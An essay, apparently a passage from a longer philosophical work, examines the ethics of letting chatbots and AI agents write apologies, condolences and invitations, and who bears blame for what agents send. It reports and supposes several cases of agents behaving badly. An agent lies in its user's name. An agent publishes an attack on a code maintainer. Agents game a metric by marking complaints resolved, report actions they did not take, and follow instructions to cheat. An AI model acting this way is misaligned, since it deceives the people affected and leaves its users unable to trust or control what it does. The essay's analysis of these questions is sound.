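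Battisti thinks what is missing is second-person authenticity, which an act has when the other person can recognise it as done by, and in character for, the person they know. Philosophers more often discuss authenticity as being true to oneself. Battisti doubts that this kind can ground duties to other people, because nobody else has access to Jamie's true self, if there is such a thing. Kia could hardly complain that Jamie had strayed from it, but she can compare what Jamie does with the Jamie she has known.

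His definition has two conditions. The authorship condition, as it may be called, is that the person performs the act, including the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about. The continuity condition is that the act fits the character the person has shown in the relationship. If a usually sober man gets drunk and makes crude jokes to his partner, he is the author of the jokes, but they do not fit the character she knows. The continuity condition allows people to change. In another example, shy Anthony takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing. His partner Tamara can still recognise him, either because he changes gradually or because she understands why he wanted to change.

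Battisti then contrasts authenticity-based obligations, which call for a personal act, with outcome-based obligations, which a person meets as long as someone achieves the result. He imagines that he has agreed to mow the lawn but is very bad at it, so he pays a gardener instead. His partner gets a better lawn and has no reason to complain. He then imagines that her sister dies and that, because he is also bad at comforting people, he pays a psychologist to console her. The psychologist may do it much better, but his partner wanted him to console her. The tasks that call for a personal act vary between couples. Grocery shopping may be a chore for one couple, while another counts on doing it together.

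Battisti places seeking forgiveness among the authenticity-based duties. When Jamie has ChatGPT write messages seeking Kia's forgiveness after an argument, Jamie fails the continuity condition because Jamie could not have produced what the messages contain. If ChatGPT had instead studied all the couple's old conversations and could write just as Jamie would, Jamie would fail the authorship condition, having worked out neither what to say nor how to organise it. Kia needs to find out whether the bond between them is intact, and messages from ChatGPT are poor evidence about that.

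The point about evidence is the most convincing part of the account. It explains why a clumsy apology can be worth more than a polished one, since Kia can tell from the clumsy one how much Jamie has understood. The continuity condition is less convincing. A proud man's first apology in twenty years moves people largely because it is out of character. Battisti later argued that someone too full of himself to apologise should accept the burden of doing so, even though it goes against his inclinations. This seems right, but the authorship condition explains it, not the continuity condition.

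The standard also depends less on Kia's opinion than its name suggests. If she never learns about ChatGPT, she will mistakenly recognise the messages as Jamie's. Battisti accepts that partners can misjudge each other in this way. Whether Jamie met the obligation therefore depends on what Jamie did, although Kia is the person with a right to complain.

### Writing the apology together

In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us* (2025), the philosopher Andrea Lavazza shares some of these concerns but argues that using a chatbot reflectively can strengthen a relationship. In his version of the case, Jamie keeps adjusting the prompt until ChatGPT produces a suitable message and then edits it, which makes the two something like co-authors. Through this process, Jamie may come to see their own limits and find words for Kia that they would not have found alone.

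Lavazza also appeals to Kant, who held that an act has moral worth when a person does it because duty requires it, whether or not they feel inclined to. On this view, there is something admirable about Jamie if Jamie recognises a duty to apologise and uses ChatGPT to fulfil it. A further argument draws on the theory of the extended mind, in which the tools people think with can be parts of their minds. If people could one day consult a language model directly and instantly, perhaps through a brain implant, the worry about Jamie and Kia might disappear, because there would be no outside helper.

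In his reply, *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025), Battisti grants that Lavazza's Jamie is much more involved. But he argues that Kia cannot tell which co-author contributed what, or whether the relationship could survive without the help. At best she can postpone her judgement and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better. Battisti credits Lavazza with pointing out this possibility, which exists because a relationship consists of many exchanges over time.

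Battisti answers the argument from Kant by pointing out that Kant never equated authenticity with following one's inclinations. He adds that Kant thought people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do. If Jamie is capable of a plain apology, Jamie's duty extends only to that, even if ChatGPT could produce a deep and persuasive one. Battisti sets the extended mind aside as a matter for a speculative future, since people today are using AI in ordinary messages and emails.

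The point about the plain apology means that Kia has no right to eloquence, which should reassure anyone who finds apologising difficult, but it does not show that an eloquent apology would be wrong. Battisti's complaint about co-authorship also conflates two failures. Jamie may not have done the thinking, or may have done it and be unable to prove it. Someone who spends an hour with ChatGPT working out why a remark was hurtful may understand it better than someone who types "ok sorry" unaided. Kia can find out whether Jamie did the thinking by asking, face to face, what the apology was for.

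The same question suggests a better answer to the extended mind argument. Even if a language model were part of Jamie's mind, Kia would still want to know whether Jamie understood what had hurt her. A fluent apology does not guarantee this, and people have always been able to apologize glibly without a language model.

### Owning the feeling and finding the words

People who use AI for such messages often defend themselves by saying that the feeling is their own and only the wording comes from the AI. The sociologist Skyler Wang and Isabella Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, found this view in many of the 131 public posts, videos, essays and news reports they examined. Users commonly described AI as a kind of translator, saying that they were already sorry but everything they wrote sounded defensive. One commenter compared the practice to picking out a nice greeting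 card. Others rejected the comparison, and one of them argued that an apology isn't really coming from a person who needs AI to write it. Their collection can't be used to estimate how common either view is, because Wang and Luppi chose varied cases and used search terms, such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", that tend to return cases where using AI caused problems.

Wang and Luppi distinguish feeling labour, the inner work of having an emotion, from articulation labour, the work of putting it into words that a partner can take in. Only the second is easy to delegate, since nobody can feel something on another person's behalf. The distinction fits the translator comparison well, but they also report cases where the two kinds of labour are hard to separate. One user could not tell whether they were angry or just hurt until ChatGPT asked about it. Sometimes the software offers a sentence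 for a vague feeling, and the user adopts both the sentence and the feeling it describes. Choosing words for Kia also requires guessing how she will take them, so if a model chooses Jamie's words, Jamie has delegated some of the thinking about her as well.

A more direct objection to the view that owning the feeling is enough is that saying "I apologise" does something as well as reporting a feeling. Wang and Luppi observe that in an apology or a declaration of love, saying it is part of the act. In *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* (2023), Kelly Weirich extends the point to finding the words. She argues that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, and that finding words for one's love is an act of love. Someone who delegates the writing therefore leaves out part of the thanking.

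In her best example, which involves no software, a man sends his new partner a love letter he wrote to his previous one. He wrote every word himself, and he may love the new partner just as much. The new partner would still have good reason to mind, because he was thinking about somebody else when he wrote it. The example counts against the view that writing the words or having the feeling is enough. The writer must also have had this particular reader in mind.

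Research can partly answer how much of that attention survives when software helps with the writing. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to spend at least fifteen minutes writing either a gratitude letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. An assistant named Ami helped all of them, either by asking questions, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby, or by completing their sentences. When one participant typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", Ami offered "thank you for always being there for me".

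Participants in all groups reported more gratitude and more satisfaction with life afterwards, and positive feelings rose more among those offered wording than among those given questions. Those given questions took more credit for the text, although the difference was clear only for the private reflections. Among the people offered wording, those who accepted more of it felt the text was less their own. Bui and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so they could not measure what the help added or took away. Their results still suggest people can accept some ready-made phrases and benefit from writing a letter. But every participant spent a quarter of an hour on the task, and someone who approves a finished thank-you note in five seconds has very little time to feel thankful.

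### Why the agent cannot apologise for itself

Since the agent made the offer that Maya has to withdraw, she might consider letting it write to Tom as her assistant and apologise for its own mistake. Chatbots often produce such apologies. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe starting a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, and then asked what the topic had been.

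Magnus and colleagues place apologies on a scale from rote apologies, such as a bank's recorded apology for a delay on its phone line, to what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of a categorical apology, including getting the facts right, accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it, naming the harm and the principle that makes it wrong, feeling appropriate emotions, and committing oneself to do better. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots' apologies, though longer than the bank's recording, carry no more weight. But Smith treats his list as an ideal that many real apologies fall short of, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that a chatbot cannot apologise at all.

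One argument that a chatbot cannot apologise is that apologising requires thoughts about oneself as the person who did wrong. Chatbots use the word "I" because people use it in the texts from which the software learned, but repeating other people's first-person sentences does not give anyone first-person beliefs. Someone who hears a stranger say "I am angry" concludes that the stranger is angry, and does not become angry herself. A second argument is that apologies repair relationships because the offender can renounce what he did and promise to behave differently, whereas a chatbot tends to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

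Magnus and colleagues add that many chatbots do not retain a conversation once the user closes it. This is less true of the agents people use in late 2026, which can work for the same person continuously and search years of messages. But Magnus and colleagues also point out that a system can perform better after apologising without having had a change of heart.

Magnus and colleagues consider whether people might usefully pretend that chatbots apologise. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can be useful, because a user who treats its output as testimony may learn something true about the world. Someone who pretends that it is sorry usually learns only what the pretence contains. Magnus and colleagues allow that this could change if a system apologised only for its errors, and more profusely for worse ones, because users could then learn from the apology how serious the error was.

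Not everyone accepts their view that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions. Williams and Bayne think language models probably have something at least somewhat like beliefs. But Maya's problem would remain even if her agent could feel remorse. Tom's friendship is with Maya, and she let software write to him in her name. An agent could not apologise for that on its own account, any more than a remorseful secretary could for her employer's carelessness. A note from "Maya's assistant" would be useful to Tom mainly for telling him that the lift was off.

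Smith's list also helps to show what the agent could contribute to an apology from Maya. The agent can state the facts accurately, name the harm and word both considerately. It cannot accept responsibility for her, regret anything on her behalf or make her resolve to check its replies in future. If she approves the draft without reading it, she has not acknowledged any facts. But suppose she reads that Tom turned down another lift because she had offered him one, realises for the first time how much trouble she has caused, and sends the message because she is sorry. Battisti would probably still find fault with her, but it is hard to deny that the agent has helped her to apologise and that Tom has received an apology from her.

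### Words that somebody else wrote

An apology or a promise can be a person's own even if someone else composed the words. Couples at a register office repeat a set form of words, and the standard wording helps everybody present know exactly what the two have undertaken. Churchgoers confess their sins in sentences that are centuries old, and nobody suspects them of insincerity for it. Battisti can accept all this, since he says that an apology need not contain original ideas, so long as its ideas emerge from a personal and emotional process.

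A bride who repeats her vows did not even choose the ideas in them. She did her thinking when she decided to marry, and she makes the promise by saying the words. The authorship condition is plausible only if it requires her to be the author of the act, whoever wrote the text. What someone must do to be the author varies with the act. A bride has to commit herself, a penitent has to recognise what he did, and a friend writing to a widow has to think about her.

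Borrowed poems fit this reading. A man who copies out a Shakespeare sonnet for his wife didn't write it, but he chose it with her in mind, and she can see whose it is. If he asks an agent for something romantic and forwards the first result, he hasn't chosen it either. Prose written by the agent can also mislead her about who wrote it, which the sonnet and the vows do not. She will naturally assume that he wrote an unsigned paragraph about their summer in Lisbon, and that he was remembering Lisbon as he wrote it, whereas nobody assumes that a groom wrote the marriage service.

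Advice from friends is a harder test, since most people see nothing wrong with it. Salon (2026) reported that when a host of the US talk show *The View* mentioned using ChatGPT to make notes to her husband "nicer", the journalist Kara Swisher asked whether she didn't have friends for that. Battisti approves of a friend or ChatGPT asking questions that help Jamie understand the argument. But he thinks a friend who reads Kia's messages and dictates the replies creates the same problem as the software, and he suggests that people reconsider how readily they accept such help.

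Battisti is consistent here, and he may well be correct. If the only concern is whether Jamie did the thinking, it would be odd to object to ChatGPT's drafts but welcome a friend's. He does see a practical difference. A friend may be busy, bad at drafting apologies, or convinced that Jamie ought to sort this out alone, whereas ChatGPT is always available and rarely refuses. People can therefore rely on it far more often, which may affect their own ability to apologise.

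AI can also make a message more personal. Salon saw no reason to use generative AI in personal interactions, except by people who need it for accessibility. Battisti permits translation, correcting typing errors, and asking whether a partner might misunderstand a passage, because none of these makes ChatGPT an author. These uses cover much of what a person with dyslexia or someone writing in a second language might need, but perhaps not all of it. A dyslexic sender might dictate her thoughts out of order and ask the agent to arrange them. A translator has to choose between a formal and an intimate word for "you", and the sender may not know the language well enough to check the choice.

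It would be harsh to conclude that such people have not really apologised. If a dyslexic friend texted Tom without help, he might mistake the jumbled sentences for a lack of thought. The agent's help would prevent that mistake. The relevant distinction seems to be between help that removes an obstacle to saying what one has thought and help that does the thinking. Arranging a dictated apology is mostly the first kind, even though it changes many more words than inventing a single sentence about how sorry the sender feels.

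Some people find it hard to know what to say. Weirich notes that explicit social scripts can suit neurodivergent people, and she thinks it is a mistake to object to a message merely because it follows a formula. She also asks whether it might be merciful to let software write the first draft of a sympathy letter if writing about grief would revive an old trauma. In that case the agent takes over some of the thinking, and the letter probably loses something. But without help the person might not write at all, and the recipient could reasonably prefer a letter that a friend needed help to write over no letter.

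### Five acts, from the least personal to the most

A text saying that a traveller has arrived depends least on who sends it. In Danaher's example, his partner asks him to text her after a long journey, and the message is valuable because it truthfully tells her that he has arrived safely. Software may even do this better than a tired person who forgets. But a text sent automatically when a phone reaches a hotel shows only that the phone is there. If his partner also likes to hear that he thought of her as soon as he got off the train, he can send that message himself.

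For a dinner invitation, it matters more that Maya picks the guests than that she writes the messages. Anyone can pass on the time and address, but Tom also learns from the invitation that Maya wants him there, which depends on her. If she chose the eight guests, the invitation loses little of its value when an agent writes to them. Some of them might miss a personal line, but they can still be sure that she wanted them to come. Tom cannot be sure of that if the agent chose the guests by counting messages.

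A birthday greeting contains almost no information. Nearly all its value comes from a particular person having remembered, or at least having taken a moment to wish the recipient well, so an agent that sends greetings to everyone in Maya's contacts delivers very little. Delegation might remove a larger share of the value from a greeting than from a letter of condolence. The greeting ranks lower here because so little is usually at stake, and most people would forgive a friend who missed the day. A reminder does much less damage than an automatic greeting, because Maya still has to think of her friend and decide what to say.

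Far more can be lost when someone delegates a condolence. Kind words may give a bereaved person some comfort wherever they come from, and practical help, such as a meal, is useful whoever provides it. But a friend's letter also shows that somebody else has been thinking about the person who died. One Foot Tsunami's *Don’t Let A.I. Write a Eulogy* (2026) quotes the writer Dan Brooks on a friend who became convinced, halfway through a eulogy, that AI had written it. The friend felt that he had heard "a computer save a man from thinking about his dead friend". He may have been wrong, since people often write formulaic eulogies themselves. Yet his complaint explains why a stock phrase from a friend who comes to the house can be worth more than a page of good prose, since the wording matters much less than whether the friend has thought about the loss.

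Institutions lose less than individuals do by delegating an expression of care. After a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent its students a letter that ChatGPT had written, and later apologised. Weirich points out that an administrator would normally have started by adapting similar letters from elsewhere. She thinks people would be just as disappointed to learn that the university had hired a freelancer, because a freelancer would also be outside the relationship. She is probably right, but few students can have thought the university was writing to them as a friend would.

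An apology depends most on who performs it, because only the person who did wrong has the standing to make one. Tom's friends can comfort him when he is sad, but they can't apologise for Maya's mistake unless she authorises it, and even then the regret has to be hers. Three blunt words from Maya can be a complete apology if she knows what she did and means them. The agent can book Tom's taxi on Saturday, however, because all that matters there is that he gets home.

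## Who carries the blame and who earns the credit

Maya's friend Leo is not among the eight guests. He hears about the dinner from Tom and texts Maya to ask what time to come. The agent, which is answering her messages that week, replies that she has had to cancel. Leo spends Saturday at home, and on Sunday he sees photographs of everyone else around her table.

The text was false and it hurt Leo. Maya may have lied to him, been careless, or done nothing wrong, depending on what she told the agent and what she could have known about it.

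### How two people share responsibility

If Maya had employed a human assistant to answer her messages, both might be at fault. In *Proxy Responsibility*, the philosopher Garcia-Godinez (2026) distinguishes who must answer for taking part in a wrong in such cases (blame responsibility) from who must make up for the damage (task responsibility).

Garcia-Godinez argues that a principal and a proxy normally share the blame because both contributed intentionally to the act. The principal authorised it and the proxy carried it out. If a homeowner and her estate agent sell a house with a defect that both know about, or ought to, both are blameworthy. He argues that each is to blame for the whole act, just as every member of a gang that kills someone is to blame for the killing and not only for their own part in it. Either party may have an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their own fault.

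If a proxy acts within his authority, the act counts as the principal's, and she owes the injured person compensation. If he exceeds his authority, the act is his own and he must compensate the injured person, although the principal may also be liable for failing to supervise him. Insurance can cover the compensation a principal owes, but it doesn't remove any blame she bears.

This account fits software poorly, because software can hardly accept a proxy's role. Garcia-Godinez gives a dog as an example of what falls outside the account. A dog's owner may have to pay for what it destroys even if she did nothing wrong, but the dog is not her proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. He describes the owner as owning the consequences without having authored the act.

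If an AI agent resembles the dog in this respect, then Maya has nobody to share the blame with, and only she or the company that sold the agent can compensate Leo when it exceeds its instructions. She inherits roughly the agent's share of the duty to compensate, because she took the risk of acting through software and it would be unfair to leave the loss with Leo, who took no such risk. But the software's blamelessness does not increase Maya's blame for what she did, because on Garcia-Godinez's account the two parties were never dividing a fixed amount.

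### What Maya ordered, foresaw or missed

Suppose Maya told the agent to put Leo off by saying that she had cancelled. She would have lied to him, just as if she had typed the message herself. Garcia-Godinez would add that she did not really authorise anything, since a principal can only pass on a power she has, and she had no right to deceive Leo. This does not excuse her. A human assistant who sent the message would also have done wrong, and under the rabbis' rule against agency for wrongdoing the sin would have been his, but the agent is not a second wrongdoer.

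Suppose Maya never mentioned a cancellation. Last month the agent got her out of a lunch by telling a colleague Maya was ill. She noticed, was amused, and left its settings alone. This time she tells it to keep the party to eight, and she expects it to make something up if anyone else asks. Some philosophers hold that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. That distinction hardly excuses Maya, because she could have prevented the lie by adding one sentence to her instructions, and she was content to benefit from it.

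In a third version she has no such warning. She asks the agent to keep the numbers down and not to hurt anyone's feelings. She means both requests sincerely, but she would have realized with a moment's thought that the easiest way to turn someone away without hurting them is to lie. If she should have seen this, she was negligent. How much she should have seen depends partly on what ordinary users can be expected to know about agents.

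Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about this in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted the incidents into 23 types. In 7.5% of incidents the agent did things outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a serious step without asking. None of the types concerns lying to a friend in the user's name. The nearest is perhaps the type in which an agent appears to succeed by missing the point of the task. In one post, an agent whose owner judged it on how quickly it resolved customers' complaints learned to mark them as resolved before the customers had confirmed it.

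These posts came mostly from coding communities, and people tend to post about things that go wrong, so the percentages do not show how often agents misbehave. But the posts make it hard for a regular user to say that nobody could have imagined an agent overstepping. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Only 36 described a specific failure of their own when asked to recall one, yet some participants recognized each of the 23 types after reading an example. People may therefore have had plenty of warning without being able to recall it. This seems a reason to judge Maya fairly gently in the third version, and to expect the company to warn her at the moment she hands over her messages.

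Suppose Maya took every reasonable precaution. She told the agent to forward any message from someone who was not on the list and never to invent an excuse. It had followed similar instructions for months, and then it lied to Leo anyway. Maya is not to blame, but she still has to tell Leo the truth, explain how it happened and try to make it up to him. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander did. Leo's disappointment is a far smaller matter, but Maya would be a poor friend if she treated the lie as if it had nothing to do with her.

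This last version is the best candidate for a responsibility gap. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people who operate machines that learn cannot predict what those machines will do, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible for it. He was describing a lack of control, and Maya certainly lacked control here. The company may be to blame if it knew that its agents told such lies or if it did not bother to test them. If the company was careful too, then nobody is to blame, as nobody is when a storm brings a tree down on a car. But Maya still owes Leo an explanation and an evening out, so the gap applies only to blame and not to other kinds of responsibility.

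A more worrying possibility is that people will deliberately avoid knowing what their agents say. If Maya stopped approving messages to avoid being held to what they said, she chose her ignorance, and it does not excuse her. In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) sets a stricter standard, arguing that using a language model is defensible only while the user keeps her own judgement and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Without these conditions, he says, delegation threatens to become moral abdication. This seems too demanding if it means that Maya must exercise her judgement every time someone asks about parking. It is much more reasonable for decisions that could hurt someone, such as turning Leo away.

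### Putting a person's name to every agent

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a code library. After he rejected an AI agent's code, the agent researched him and published a post attacking him. The agent's owner later contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece in Undark, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls the excuse that the software did it "responsibility laundering". He fears that granting legal personhood to AI systems would make this excuse official.

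Schiavi proposes instead that every agent be traceable to a person who authorised it. An "authority envelope" sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop and ask. A publicly named "human-of-record" approves the envelope, remains answerable for the agent, and can pause or disable it at any time. A record links each of the agent's actions to its authorisation.

Shambaugh did not know whose agent had attacked him, and a name would have helped. Leo already has a name because the text came from Maya's number, so the envelope would be more useful in his case. Schiavi points out that permission to "use email" is much too vague. Maya's envelope might let the agent give the eight guests the date and address and answer their practical questions, but require it to pass anything from anyone else on to her, so Leo's text would have reached her. Writing such rules is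 tedious, and people use agents partly to avoid tedious work, so companies would probably have to supply sensible defaults.

The record also has to be accurate. About a tenth of the incidents in the posts that Mittal and colleagues studied involved agents reporting things they had not done. If the agent tells Maya in its summary that it "updated Leo about Saturday", she learns almost nothing about what it said unless she opens the thread.

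Schiavi holds the named person answerable even when the agent acts outside its envelope. This is fair if being answerable means explaining what happened and repairing the damage, but it would be unfair to infer that the person is always to blame. Maya did not train the model and cannot inspect it. Under a rule that applied only to users, the company that trained it could escape attention.

### Hiring other people to be selfish

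People also react to delegation in ways that have little to do with how much responsibility anyone has. Economists first studied this with human go-betweens. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases almost nothing. Principals could hire someone to be mean for them instead of doing it themselves.

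In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a decision protects people from punishment. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The fair division gave everyone 5 points. The unfair one gave 9 points each to the first two players and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could choose a division or leave the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair one. In some sessions, one of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

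When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, recipients punished mainly the second and punished the first very little. Players apparently anticipated this, since delegation was three times as common when recipients could punish. In a ten-round version, recipients did not become harsher towards players who delegated, and players delegated more over time.

Sparing the first player has some justification, because the second could have chosen to be fair. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) removed that justification by leaving the intermediary to choose between two unfair outcomes. Delegating still reduced the punishment for the person who had delegated, though he was no less responsible than if he had been selfish directly, since he had made a fair outcome impossible. The intermediary drew extra punishment only when he had a choice, not when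 he merely set off a random draw. Bartling and Fischbacher likewise found that leaving the decision to a die shifted some blame, but less than leaving it to a person. An AI agent presumably falls somewhere between a die and a person. Unlike the roll of a die, the text telling Leo that Maya had cancelled looks as if someone had decided to send it.

Delegating only the delivery of bad news can have the opposite effect. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients how the decision maker had divided the money. When it was possible to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson had announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. So a principal cannot count on a messenger to soften the reaction to a decision that is plainly her own.

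### Dishonesty by degrees of vagueness

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people are more willing to cheat through a machine. Their 597 American participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so anyone who reported ten sixes would collect 60 cents whatever the die showed. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

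| How participants reported the rolls | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | About 95% |
| By rules | State what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

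The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people feel less guilty when their instructions are vague. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who asks for profit can leave the lying to the machine. The version of Leo's case in which Maya orders the lie differs in a very similar way from the one in which she merely expects it.

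Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have counted as honest about one time in seven. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that 85% of people are dishonest when they give a machine a goal. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of the share of honest people, so people did cheat more with the dial.

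Maya instructs her agent in ordinary words, which Köbis and colleagues also tested. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. In a further experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for humans.

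The agents differed far more. Human agents carried out between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may be quite different for the agents people use now. Still, the results show that a sender who replaces a person with a model may lose a chance to reconsider. If Maya asked a secretary to tell Leo that she had cancelled, the secretary might refuse, or at least ask her whether she was sure.

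Köbis and colleagues tried several reminders to make the models more honest. A flat prohibition on misreporting the die roll, added to the end of the user's instructions, helped much more than a general statement about fairness and integrity. They find this discouraging because no company can write a separate prohibition for every task. But Maya could have written one for her task, "Never make up an excuse," in a few seconds, which makes it harder to forgive her for leaving it out.

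### Feeling less responsible

A person can feel less responsible for something without being less responsible for it. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. If they were willing to spend longer on the experiment, they could have ChatGPT complete the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% chose to involve it, and they gave significantly less than the others. Tontrup and Sprigman compared this with a control condition in which an ordinary program did the same job, to separate the effect of seeming to deal with an agent from the effect of having an intermediary.

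People decided for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, and generous people were more likely to do so, so a preference for it among selfish people probably does not explain why its users gave little. The pattern suggests that generous people wanted relief from a guilt that selfish people did not expect to feel. Those who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it. They were mistaken, at least about responsibility for the amount given, because passing on a code does not make anybody's gift smaller. The allocators were exactly as responsible for keeping the money as they would have been without ChatGPT.

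Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied a decision that offered participants no profit. In two experiments, 5,639 people could choose between a $5 donation that would buy one child a mosquito net and a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A, or delegate the choice. In representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when they could delegate to an AI and 18.3% when they could delegate to another participant. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger if they had delegated to an AI. This is a correlation, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

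In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI gave as a reason that it would decide better. Hardly anyone said this about a human delegate. Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about how the AI worked, and it was trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves. People also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when they could delegate a real donation to it than when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech infer that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to hand over the decision. The effect was small, but it shows that people can feel less responsible because of a belief they haven't checked. If Maya tells herself that the agent handles awkward situations better than she does, she should have some reason to think so.

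Not everyone who delegates is trying to avoid blame. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports on games in which players could leave decisions to an AI, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret. Players delegated over half of the decisions about whether to trust another player, and in nearly every game they delegated more when the other person could not tell. Someone who wanted the other person to blame the AI instead would prefer to delegate openly. People who hide it may want convenience or relief from their own conscience, or they may expect others to react badly to the AI.

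### When people are fairer through a machine

Other experiments found the opposite. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interactions are mediated by autonomous agents* (2018) that people bargained more fairly when they programmed an agent to bargain for them than when they dealt with the other person directly. In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), they found that people programmed self-driving cars to give more weight to the common good than they did when making each decision at the wheel. They argued that programming in advance makes immediate selfish rewards less vivid, so people think about wider goals.

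Timing may explain part of the conflict with the die-rolling results, but not all of it. Participants who wrote rules for the die-rolling program also decided in advance, and they were less honest than those who reported each roll. In the bargaining games, however, another person can refuse an insulting offer. A player who must tell an agent in advance how to treat that person is likely to think about what the other person would accept. The die-rollers had no other player to consider, and the recipients of the $10 divisions could not object.

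Agents may encourage fairness when the user has to specify how to treat someone who can respond, and selfishness when the user can state a goal that benefits her and ignore how the agent achieves it. No experiment here varies all these conditions together, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question. If this explanation is right, the same agent could make Maya fairer or more selfish, depending on how she instructs it. Deciding on Monday what it should say to friends she has not invited would make her think about how they will feel, whereas she could tell it to "keep it to eight" without considering them.

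### Credit for a thoughtful evening

Suppose the agent learns from old messages that Priya is vegetarian and orders her a separate dish. Priya is touched because she mistakenly thinks Maya remembered. If the agent had instead missed a nut allergy and Priya had become seriously ill, few people would accept that leaving the food to software made Maya blameless, because a host is supposed to check.

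Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that the imbalance between credit and blame is general. People earn credit for a good result through skill and effort, so they earn less when a model supplies these. But carelessness, which takes no skill or effort, is enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result. A sender who delegates can therefore lose much of the credit while remaining open to nearly all the blame.

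The imbalance predates AI. When a host hires a caterer, guests thank her for her generosity but don't compliment her cooking, and they still complain to her if the food makes them ill. She loses credit for the part she handed over. Maya can still deserve thanks for opening her home, and if she told the agent to find out what everyone could eat, that was itself considerate. She deserves less credit if she just told it to arrange the food and it happened to be thorough.

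In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore how much credit and blame users of language models deserved. Participants generally gave more credit for a beneficial result when the user's own earlier writing had shaped the model, but this made little difference to the blame for a harmful one. Maya's agent has learned from years of her messages, so by this standard she might deserve some credit for a witty invitation in her style. Those messages are a weaker reason to credit her with kindness, because they may show that she was attentive to Priya two years ago but not that she gave any thought to Priya's dinner.

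When people delegate to other people, observers seem to reduce both credit and blame. Hüholt and Szech cite studies in which delegating lowered both the punishment for selfish decisions and the rewards for generous ones. In another study they cite, observers rewarded delegators less for choosing a machine than for choosing a person. In yet another, delegators were punished less for a bad result if they had used a machine. So observers agree with Porsdam Mann and colleagues about credit, but they tend to be more lenient about blame than the argument from carelessness would justify. People also tend to be lenient with themselves. Hüholt and Szech describe work by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people held an AI more responsible for a wrong they had committed with it than for one somebody else had committed with it, although the AI can't be more responsible just because the person judging it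 took part.

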